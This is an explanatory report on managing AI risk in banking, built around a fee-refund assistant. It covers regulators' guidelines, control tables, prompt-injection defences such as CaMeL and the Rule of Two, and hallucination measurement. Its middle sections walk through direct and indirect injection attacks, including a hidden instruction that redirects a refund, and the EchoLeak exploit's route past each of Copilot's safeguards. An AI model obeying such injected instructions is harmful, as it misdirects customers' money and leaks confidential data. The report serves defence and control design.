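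MAS instead sets broad expectations for firms and provides separate practical material to help them comply. It issued its guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026, according to Tan's *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (2026). They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Firms should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on life cycle controls and capability by 7 October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

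The later date applies to most of the technical work. *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, a summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim, lists data management, fairness, human oversight, testing, monitoring and change management among the life cycle controls in the consultation draft. It also reports that MAS proposed a 12-month transition for all the guidelines. Firms therefore got an extra year for the controls that take longest to build. The guidelines also make firms accountable for the risks of third-party AI, and MAS plans further consultation on agents.

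For practical detail, firms can use the handbook, its companion guide and a toolkit that MAS published in March 2026. The toolkit covers traditional, generative and agentic AI, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026). Keeping this detail out of the guidelines is sensible, because banks and regulators can revise a handbook much faster than a regulator can consult on new guidelines.

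US state regulators have approached the problem through examinations. On 16 September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, released an AI Supervisory Framework for examiners of state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms (press release, Targeted News Service). It contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). The framework covers generative AI, which federal model risk guidance leaves out (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026).

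The 79% figure is a share of banks, not of their assets, and many state-chartered banks are small. A community bank well below the $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2 may therefore face specific questions about its chatbot sooner than it expected. By November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision and setting more concrete expectations for how firms document its use, manage its risks and protect consumers, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026).

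The EU has put its requirements into law, but the main ones do not apply yet. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, set these later dates (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The listed uses include assessing people's creditworthiness. An assistant that only explains fees would probably fall outside them, but the bank would have to reassess that if the assistant began helping to decide who gets an overdraft.

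### A control table for the fee assistant

The table below applies this approach to the fee assistant after it gains the refund tool. The numbers are examples, and a bank would set its own based on the number of conversations and the harm an error could cause.

| Risk | Control | Owner | Evidence | Trigger for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or unsupported answers | A second model compares each reply with the retrieved passages; staff grade a weekly sample | Head of customer service | Log of blocked replies; error rate and size of the graded sample | Error rate above 1%, or a new model version |
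| Outdated documents | The search covers only approved documents with an expiry date | Fee policy manager | List of documents, approvals and removals | Any change to the fee schedule |
| Unequal treatment | Testers run matched conversations that differ only in signs of the customer's group or in writing style | Head of fair lending | Rate of refund offers for each version, with the number of tests | A gap above the agreed limit, or new standing instructions |
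| Prompt injection | Red teamers attack through the chat and uploaded files; payment software enforces a refund limit | Head of application security | All test results, including successful attacks; tests of the limit | A new tool or file type, or a successful attack |
| Third-party data exposure | Software removes account numbers before text leaves the bank; the contract limits what the provider may keep | Data protection officer | Samples of outgoing text; contract terms; list of subcontractors | A new vendor, subcontractor or type of data |
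| Wrong refunds | An employee approves each refund above $50 | Head of payments | Approvals, rejections, time per decision and later reversals | More reversals, or approval of nearly every request |
| Questions outside the permitted purpose | A filter redirects requests for tax or investment advice | Product manager | Redirected and missed requests, by subject | A new subject exceeding 2% of conversations |

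The trigger column specifies which checks to repeat after a change, a decision SR 11-7 left to banks. When staff correct the fee schedule, they rerun the tests of retrieval and unsupported answers but don't need to repeat the bias tests or review the vendor contract. Each row has its own owner, but the bank still needs one person above them who can switch off the whole application. The first two rows also depend on each other, because the second model may approve a reply that accurately repeats an outdated fee.

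An employee approving nearly every refund is a trigger because it could mean either that the assistant is choosing refunds well or that the employee has stopped reading them. The bank could find out which by having a second person review a sample without seeing the first decision.

### The paperwork objection

A bank could complete every row of this table and still have an unsafe assistant. The red team might try ten well-known attacks that the model provider already blocks and record ten passes. The auditor would still find an owner, a date and a signed report. Long lists make this more likely because staff have less time to think about each item. If a small bank spent two hours a year on each of the 230 objectives in the US framework, the work would take 460 hours, or nearly three months of one person's time.

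FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* calls implementing that framework "a heavy lift" and warns that firms without an inventory of their AI will struggle to decide what to do first. The warning is plausible, although FTI advises companies on such projects and so has some interest in making them sound difficult. The framework does include a questionnaire about an institution's stage of AI adoption, which should help smaller banks avoid some of the work.

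Lists can also draw attention away from what they omit. A team that worked only from the Singapore handbook might spend weeks on toxic output, which is unlikely to be the fee assistant's most serious problem, and little time on instructions hidden in uploaded letters.

Defenders can rightly answer that a good control list requires evidence of results as well as activity, but that evidence is harder to collect than it looks. Suppose staff grade 200 randomly chosen replies in a week and find no errors. If 1% of all replies were wrong, a sample of that size would still contain no errors about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). With 50,000 replies a week, about 500 wrong answers would go out even though the sample showed none. The bank should therefore record the sample size and combine several weeks of results before it relaxes a control.

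There is little evidence on whether these frameworks reduce failures. The Singapore banks described controls based on their own experience, but they didn't publish failure rates before and after adopting them. *Approaches to Responsible Governance of GenAI in Organizations* (2025) draws on existing governance models, expert roundtables and real uses to recommend adaptable risk assessments and continuous monitoring. This shows what practitioners find sensible, but not that firms following the advice have fewer failures. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of failure rates at similar firms with and without such a framework.

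Part of the reason is that most of the lists are new. Even with more time, simply comparing banks that adopt a voluntary framework with those that don't would be misleading, because well-run banks are more likely to adopt one and would probably have fewer failures anyway. Singapore's phased dates might allow a comparison before and after October 2028, but better monitoring finds more errors, so recorded failures could rise even if actual failures fell.

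A single bank can get better evidence about its own controls by running the same 1,000 test questions with the second model switched on and off, then having people grade the replies without knowing which setup produced them. If unsupported answers fell from 40 to 15 but the check also blocked 60 correct replies, the bank would have a rough estimate of the check's benefits and drawbacks. It could repeat this for other controls and drop those that make no measurable difference. The refund limit is much easier to assess, because a tester can request a payment above the limit and see whether the payment software refuses it.

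## The view that limiting access and authority comes first

Security engineers would build the whole application around controls that work whatever the language model writes, such as a refund limit in the payment software. A language model processes its instructions and everyone else's text as one stream, and it can't reliably tell them apart. The engineers conclude that a bank should assume somebody will sometimes mislead the fee assistant, and should decide in advance how much harm that can cause. Better prompts, filters and tests are still worth having, but they are secondary.

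### How an injection works

The fee assistant's software can label the parts of the model's input, such as the bank's standing instructions and the customer's message, but the labels are text too. Training makes the model likely to favour the bank's instructions over the customer's, but the way it calculates the next word does not guarantee that it will.

In a direct injection, the customer is the attacker. She asks about her $35 fee and adds a passage that imitates a new instruction from the bank about who qualifies for refunds. The passage becomes part of the model's input and makes the model more likely to write a refund request. The model writes one, and the payment software issues the refund because the request is properly formed and comes from an assistant with permission to send it.

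In an indirect injection, the customer is the victim. Suppose she downloads a template complaint letter from a website that offers help with bank charges, and uploads it to the chat. The attacker, who owns the website, has hidden an instruction in the letter in text too faint for her to notice. The bank's software extracts all the text, visible or not, and the model writes a refund request naming the attacker's account. The customer may see only a polite reply that her refund is on its way. The attacker needs no login, and the same letter can work on every customer who downloads it.

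In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that he coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. SQL is the language websites use to query databases. On a carelessly written site, a visitor can type SQL commands into a search box and the database will run them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the database a command with a blank in it and send the visitor's text separately. The database never interprets the text that fills the blank as a command, so it treats an attack typed into the search box as text to search for.

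Language models have no such blank. In December 2025, David C made this argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), where he is a technical director. He wrote that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'" (a token is a word or word fragment). Detectors, special training and markings around untrusted text all try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection.

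David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its authority for someone who has less. The fee assistant fits this description well because it can refund fees and the customer can't. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable", so he tells designers to assume that an attacker could use every tool the model can use. If a bank can't tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, the job may not suit a language model.

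The argument for limits doesn't depend on attacks succeeding often, because an attacker can try the same letter on thousands of customers. Models do now resist many known attacks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tried 949 injected tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without any added defence, and none succeeded. They warn against reading this as immunity, since the benchmark may lack strong enough attacks. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) supports that warning, reporting that OpenAI's own automated attacker consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

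### The EchoLeak flaw

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that searches an employee's emails and files to answer her questions. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak confidential data by sending the employee one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct how the attack got past each of Microsoft's safeguards:

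1. A classifier screened incoming text for injections. The attacker phrased the email as an ordinary business request to a human reader, and the classifier missed it.
2. When the employee later asked Copilot about internal matters, its search retrieved the email together with confidential files. The attacker's instructions and the company's secrets were now in the same input.
3. Copilot wrote a reply containing the address of an outside image, with confidential details inside the address. A filter was supposed to remove outside links but didn't recognise the format.
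4. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, without a click. It could only contact approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that passed the request on to the attacker.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. The company found no evidence that anyone had used the attack. EchoLeak therefore shows that data theft was possible in a widely used product, but we can't infer from it how often such theft happens.

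Each safeguard was reasonable on its own, but most relied on recognising harmful text, and none kept a stranger's email out of an input that also contained confidential files. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating the two, but concede that Copilot would then ignore some relevant emails.

Willison lists flaws similar to EchoLeak in fourteen other products and features between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left, which limited what a misled model could do.

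### Least privilege in the fee assistant

In the fee assistant's original design, the model writes a refund request that names an account and an amount, so an attacker who controls the model's output controls both. The bank can remove that control by changing the tool so that the payment software lists the customer's fees from the last 90 days and the model can only pick one. The software then looks up the amount and returns the money to the account that paid the fee, so the hidden instruction in the template letter can no longer specify the attacker's account.

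The bank should also tie each session to the customer who logged in, so that no wording can give her access to her neighbour's account. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) recommend this for a shop's customer service chatbot in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. The payment software must check each refund as well as the identity of the program requesting it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised.

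A limit on each refund is not enough either. If the limit is $50 and an attack works on 2,000 accounts, the bank can lose $100,000 without any payment exceeding the limit. The bank also needs limits per customer and per day, and an alarm when the model requests something the software refuses. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed requests may be the first sign of one.

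He also passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. When it reads the template letter, it should have the privileges of an unknown website owner, who has none at the bank. When it reads the customer's own message, it should be able to do only what she could do on the bank's website. She can't issue refunds there, so the decision to pay should rest on information she can't write herself, such as the fee record and her number of refunds this year.

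### Keeping dangerous combinations apart

Data theft through an injection requires three things, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Copilot had all three. Removing any one of them prevents the attack, but it is easy to overlook outward channels such as a link the user might click or an image that loads automatically.

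Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this to harmful actions. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without a person's approval or another reliable check. The fee assistant with a refund tool has all three. Blocking uploaded files wouldn't be enough, because the customer's own messages are untrustworthy too. Hiding account data from the assistant would make it useless for questions about particular fees. The bank therefore has to restrict refunds, through staff approval or the fixed list of fees.

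Meta allows an agent to move between combinations during a session if the switch can't complete an attack. For example, an agent could browse the web and then lose its ability to communicate before opening internal files. The rule is useful in a first design meeting because product managers can apply it without knowing how models work. But it is crude, because it treats a tool that reverses one $35 fee the same as a tool that wires $1 million.

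### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the stricter principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They think general-purpose agents built on today's language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they propose six designs that each give up some generality. The table applies these designs to the fee assistant.

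| Pattern | How it would work | What an attacker could still do | What the bank gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger an action on the list | Requests that nobody foresaw |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its steps before it opens the letter | Alter the content of a step, such as the wording of an email | Steps that depend on what the letter contains |
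| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each uploaded file and returns only "yes" or "no" | Falsify the answer for that file | Tasks that combine details from several files |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads the letter and has no tools | Falsify what the second model extracts | Tasks that are hard to plan without seeing the letter |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a complete program, which ordinary software runs | Falsify values that the program uses | Tasks that need a new plan halfway through |
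| Context minimisation | Software deletes the customer's message before the model writes its final reply | Influence which search or action runs | Replies that respond to her exact words |

For a customer service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues favour the action-selector and context-minimisation patterns, because attacks are most likely to come through the user's own message. In one version, software compares each request with a list of approved ones and runs the closest match. That would suit password resets and fee reversals but fail customers with unusual problems, who most need help.

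The ten case studies in the paper describe these trade-offs but give no attack rates or counts of lost tasks, so those measurements have to come from implemented systems.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known system of this type. It combines the dual-model and code patterns with a record of where every piece of data came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the parts, which would fit together as follows if a customer asked the fee assistant to refund the fee mentioned in her letter and email her a confirmation:

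1. A planning model sees her request and a description of the tools, but not the letter. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: read the letter, extract the date of the fee, find the fee, refund it, send the email.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program. It passes the letter to a quarantined model that has no tools and returns only a date.
3. The interpreter stores the date with tags that record its source and who may read it. The planning model never sees the date itself.
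4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against policies that the bank's programmers wrote. One policy might require the receiving account to come from the bank's own records.

An instruction hidden in the letter can still corrupt the date, so the bank might refund the wrong fee. But the instruction can't add a payment to the program, because the program existed before any model read the letter.

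The tags follow a method called information-flow control. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies it to agents that run shell commands, describes the two usual labels: integrity, which records whether data is trusted, and confidentiality, which records who may read it. When a program combines data, the result takes the stricter label. Suppose the customer and the bank may read her balance, but only the bank may read an internal fraud note. Only the bank may then read a summary of both, because {customer, bank} ∩ {bank} = {bank}, so the interpreter blocks any attempt to email the summary to the customer.

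Some systems apply one rule to all labels, while CaMeL has programmers write a policy for each tool. According to *SPA* (2026), individual policies can express more, but the guarantee then depends on how correct and complete they are. If a programmer forgets to restrict the email tool, CaMeL will enforce the policy as written and leave the tool unrestricted.

CaMeL also checks only one tool call at a time, so it has no natural way to require that the assistant resolve every complaint or pass it to a person before finishing. Nikolaou and colleagues add a step that checks the whole program before it runs. This step can verify, for instance, that no path through the program sends money when the recipient or the amount came from untrusted text. If a path does, the planning model receives the offending sequence and tries again.

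For the fee assistant, the more serious gap is that CaMeL trusts the user. That is a natural assumption for a personal assistant, whose owner has no reason to attack it, but a bank's customer may have a reason. If she types the injection herself, the planning model treats it as a legitimate request. The restrictions on the refund tool would still apply, so a bank that adopted CaMeL would need to keep them.

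### Security gained and tasks lost

In its first results on AgentDojo, a test with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated workplaces and 35 attacker goals, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks with comparable task performance, according to the summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports that another system based on information-flow control had only a "modest loss in utility" on the same test.

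Tests from 2026 confirm the security but find a much larger loss. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used an attacker that revises its hidden text over six rounds, learning only whether each version worked. It tested ten defences on three of AgentDojo's four settings, with five models, most of them small. The table gives averages over those models for three defences that restrict what the agent can do. Progent checks each tool call against a least-privilege policy, which it can update as the task proceeds. DRIFT plans in advance and uses a language model to judge departures from the plan.

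| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 73% |
| Progent | 4% | 67% |
| DRIFT | 4% | 54% |
| CaMeL | 1% | 37% |

CaMeL let through at most 1.8% of attacks on any model, but it roughly halved the number of tasks the agents completed. With GPT-4o-mini, completion fell from 67% to 26%. Progent let through a few more attacks but reduced task completion by only six points. A bank could reasonably prefer Progent for an assistant that can do little harm.

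More capable models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped to create CaMeL, measured an average loss of 21.6 percentage points across five models on a set of multi-step professional tasks. The two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Fable 5, lost an average of 13.4 points. The researchers also had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planning model writes code for data it will never see. A bank would have to do the same for its own tools.

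Their attack results came from a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work. With CaMeL on each agent, average attack success fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. Protecting each agent separately is not enough, however, because all the remaining attacks succeeded when an agent put untrusted text into its request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. Sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels reduced attack success to zero.

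AgentDojo also overstates the usefulness of systems that plan in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, averaging seven steps, in which some outside instructions are helpful, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in. CaMeL, DRIFT and Progent lost much of their usefulness on the new tasks. Progent had difficulty writing accurate policies for a larger set of tools. When Ma and colleagues ran it on these tasks with GPT-4o-mini, completion fell from 47% to 7%.

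One newer design, ROPE, did far better on the same tasks, completing 43% while 3% of attacks succeeded. It lets the agent change its plan but accepts a sensitive value, such as a payment recipient, only if the value traces back to the user. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, no attack succeeded against it with any of four models, and completion ranged from 13 percentage points lower to 6 points higher than without a defence. With only 16 banking tasks, each is worth about 6 points. Four people worked on both *AutoDojo* and ROPE, so an independent test would be more convincing.

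Other researchers are trying different ways to recover the lost tasks. *Language-Based Agent Control* lets the model that reads untrusted text use some tools, but labels restrict which calls it can make afterwards. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) moves the checks into the operating system, which can observe what the agent does however the attacker words the injection. In that paper's tests, CaMeL was nearly as secure as the new system but completed considerably fewer tasks.

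The principle can also fail when it is adapted to other kinds of agents. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's central idea to agents that run shell commands, and this barely changed how often attacks succeeded. Its adaptation of Progent reduced usefulness by 64–75% on three of four models. The paper limits these conclusions to its simplified versions of the two systems. But a vendor's "CaMeL-style" product could also be a simplified version, so a bank should ask for test results on the product it is buying.

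### What limits cost and what they miss

One objection to strict limits is that they stop an assistant from handling situations the bank didn't foresee, which is why the bank bought it. A bank may want the fee assistant to read a letter about a bereavement or a lost job and decide whether to be generous. The letter would then influence a payment, and security engineers want to prevent outside text from doing that. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends adding information-flow labels to least privilege, but acknowledges that cautious restrictions can block legitimate work of this kind. Meta also accepts that some sought-after uses, such as background processes where human approval is disruptive, won't fit its rule easily.

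How much this matters depends on the job. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 refund requests a month and fixed rules can settle 8,000 of them from the fee record. Limiting the assistant gives up almost nothing on those. For the other 2,000, the assistant can summarise the letter and an employee can decide. The bank still saves a lot of labour, though less than it hoped. A general office assistant like Copilot is a much harder case because most of its job is reading strangers' emails alongside internal files. The losses on AgentDyn are more relevant to Copilot than to the fee assistant.

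The other objection is harder to answer, because the limits don't prevent false or biased answers. Meta states that its rule doesn't protect against hallucinations, an agent's own mistakes, or misinformation that an attacker plants in a reply. An assistant with no tools can still wrongly tell a widow that the bank never waives fees after a death. If she believes it, she won't apply, and the payment software will have no request to check. An assistant could also offer refunds mainly to customers who write confident English, and every refund would still go to the right account and stay under the limit.

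## Whether false output can be measured and kept within limits

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly replied that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline refused his claim because its policy did not allow applications after travel. In February 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

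Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's words, and that the reply linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal rejected both arguments because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would easily apply to a bank.

A model provider fared better in May 2025, when a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case about a false ChatGPT answer concerning a radio host. The journalist who received the answer had seen warnings about errors and did not believe what it said. But a customer who asks a bank about its fees has good reason to believe the reply, so the bank should expect to be held responsible for it even if another company supplied the model.

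Banks already tolerate some errors, such as misquoted fees and misdirected payments. Managers set an acceptable error rate and act when errors exceed it. Supporters of extending model risk management to generative AI would treat false answers the same way. A low measured rate of false answers might even help a bank show that it took reasonable care.

False answers differ greatly in the harm they do. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, suggest weighting each possible answer by its cost. The expected loss is L = Σ pᵢCᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of answer i and Cᵢ is its cost. Suppose 2% of the fee assistant's replies misstate a branch's opening hours, at a cost of $1 each, and 0.1% wrongly deny a customer's right to dispute a charge, at a cost of $500 each. The wrong opening hours cost an average of 2 cents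 per reply and the wrong denials cost 50 cents, although the denials are twenty times rarer. A single tolerance for all false answers would therefore be close to useless. A bank needs a separate tolerance for each kind of statement, and for some kinds it may not want to rely on a rate at all.

### False statements and unsupported statements

The usual definition of hallucination covers two faults that need different tests. A statement is false if it doesn't match the facts, and unsupported if the documents supplied to the model don't back it up. If a bank's assistant invents a fee waiver for bereaved customers, its answer is both false and unsupported. If the search step retrieves last year's fee schedule and the assistant repeats a fee that has since changed, the answer is false but supported. If the assistant adds that many other banks charge overdraft fees too, the statement is true but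 unsupported.

Software can check fairly easily whether the documents support an answer, because both are available. This is called a grounding check. Checking whether the answer is true requires someone who knows the bank's current policy, or a trusted record of it.

Public tests also differ in whether they measure support or truth. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, measures support by giving models more than 7,700 articles to summarise and telling them to decline if the text is inadequate. Quiz-style tests, in which the model has to answer from memory, measure truth, so their scores cannot be used interchangeably with Vectara's.

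### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace false answers to two stages of training. In the first, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. They show that this produces errors even if every document is accurate.

Their proof compares writing a correct answer with the easier job of judging whether a given answer is correct. Any language model can do the easier job after a fashion: count an answer as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. If the model often misjudges answers in this way, it must also often write wrong ones. Roughly,

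error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging.

The full result subtracts two corrections. One is small when a question has far more wrong answers than right ones, and the other is small when the model's probabilities match how often things occur in the training text, which pretraining encourages.

A model can easily tell right from wrong when facts follow a pattern, as spelling does, so the bound doesn't force many errors there. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen someone's birthday can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues estimate how much is missing using Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations that appear exactly once is a good guide to how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. It will rarely get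 a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times.

A bank's rule on refunding a $35 fee is much more like a person's birthday than the name of a capital city, because it may appear on only one web page or only in an internal manual. It may also have changed since the model's training ended.

Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. But most tests of models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded this way. Under that scoring, a guess with any chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know", so developers, who want high scores, end up with models that guess.

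"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for wrong answers in each test question. If a model should answer only when it is more than t confident, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and declining scores 0. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so answering at 80% confidence has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, and the model does better to decline.

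Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which benefits from an explanation that moves some of the blame from developers to the people who write benchmarks. Developers still choose which scores to pursue. The authors' affiliation doesn't affect the mathematics, which also shows that false answers are avoidable. A program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, but it would be a much less useful product.

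### What current models get wrong

Models have improved a lot in the past year. When the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched a hard quiz called AA-Omniscience in November 2025, even the best models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The quiz's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67, even though the company has removed the questions that had become too easy.

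Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, so its net score of 67 implies that about 12% of its answers are wrong. It declines or gives a partial answer on the remaining 9%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. For Claude Fable 5.2, the rate is 12/21, or about 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, at 4%.

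A hallucination rate of 57% doesn't mean that most of a model's answers are false, and a rate of 4% doesn't show how many questions a model can answer. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that presumably declines most questions. A program that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. For the fee assistant, the bank should ask for the shares of all questions that the model gets right, gets wrong and declines, because a model can do well on any one of these measures while doing badly on the others.

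Accuracy is harder to maintain in longer conversations. The HalluHard benchmark starts with 950 questions on law, medicine, research and programming, and a separate model adds two follow-up questions to each. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 30% of cases even with web search, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking in 38.2%. Newer models have since replaced both, and the questions were chosen to be difficult, so a bank should not expect the same rates. The results do show how much measured rates can change when a test includes follow-up questions. Hallucinations also still appear in professional work. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes them in court filings by prominent law firms as recently as April 2026.

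*A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management*, in the *Journal of Operational Risk*, describes a pilot on 100 excerpts from public risk documents, in which structured governance cut the hallucination rate from 14.2% to 3.1%. This much-quoted result is now mostly of historical interest because the pilot used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which no bank would choose today. Fixing the version was sensible for the experiment because it kept updates from affecting the comparison. The percentages can't be shares of 100 excerpts, since those would be whole numbers, so they are probably shares of statements or repeated runs. Several errors may then come from one difficult excerpt, and the pilot provides less independent evidence than readers might assume from such precise figures.

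### Retrieval and citation checks

Retrieval deals directly with the birthday problem, because the model no longer has to remember the bank's rules. In HalluHard, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate from around 60% to about 30%. This is a large gain, but it leaves half the errors in place, so the bank also needs to check what the model did with the documents. A citation check can work as follows:

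1. The software gives each retrieved passage a label, and the bank's instructions tell the model to attach a label to every factual statement.
2. When the reply is ready, the software confirms that each label belongs to a passage it really retrieved. This catches invented sources.
3. If the reply contains a quotation, the software compares it with the passage word for word.
4. A classifier or a second language model judges whether the passage supports the statement.
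5. The software removes any statement that fails, or replaces the whole reply with a referral to staff.

The Air Canada reply would have passed the second step, since it linked to a real page about bereavement travel, but failed the fourth, because that page contradicted the reply. Giving customers a link to check for themselves is therefore a much weaker control than checking the reply against the linked page before they see it.

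The fourth step is also the method's least reliable. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports tests of hallucination detectors on summaries by ten models, in which people had marked the unsupported parts. The small classifiers trained for this task performed poorly. The method can also miss omissions. If a passage allows a fee waiver after a death only for accounts in one name, a reply that leaves out that condition may not contradict the passage.

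An expired fee schedule passes every step, so the bank still needs the document owners and expiry dates in its control table.

### Declining to answer

A bank can tell the assistant to say that it doesn't know unless the retrieved passages answer the question. This takes almost no work to set up. More advanced versions set a confidence threshold, as in the scoring rule above. But the model has to estimate its own confidence, and its estimates are often too high.

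Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested stated thresholds on four models with 4,326 short factual questions. The models declined more often when the penalty for a wrong answer was larger. But with a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

Declining too often also causes problems. A customer who gets "please call us" three times will stop using the assistant, or will ask a general chatbot that doesn't have the bank's policies. Models can also fail to answer by accident. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested models on requests they should have refused, which were to write code using software packages that don't exist. It found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps first, can use up their whole output allowance on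 those steps and never reply.

### Agreement across repeated answers

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer when asked again. Kalai and colleagues used this in the same experiment by having each model answer a question twice and compare its answers. If the answers agreed, the model gave the first one. Otherwise, it declined. The table shows the results when the questions mentioned no penalty. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the accuracy and penalised scores in the paper, and the model declined the remaining questions.

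| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with agreement check | Wrong, with agreement check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5, which already declined often. It also reduced the share of right answers by 3 to 13 points, a loss that a bank would probably accept in exchange for fewer wrong answers. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, however, every model looks worse with the check, which illustrates the incentive that Kalai and colleagues criticize.

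Agreement does not prove that an answer is correct. Of the answers the models still gave, between 13% (Gemini 3 Pro) and 37% (Claude Opus 4.5) were wrong. The quiz is hard and the models had no documents to work from, so the fee assistant should do far better.

Semantic entropy extends the idea to more than two answers. The software asks the same question several times, groups the replies by meaning and measures how widely they spread:

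H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

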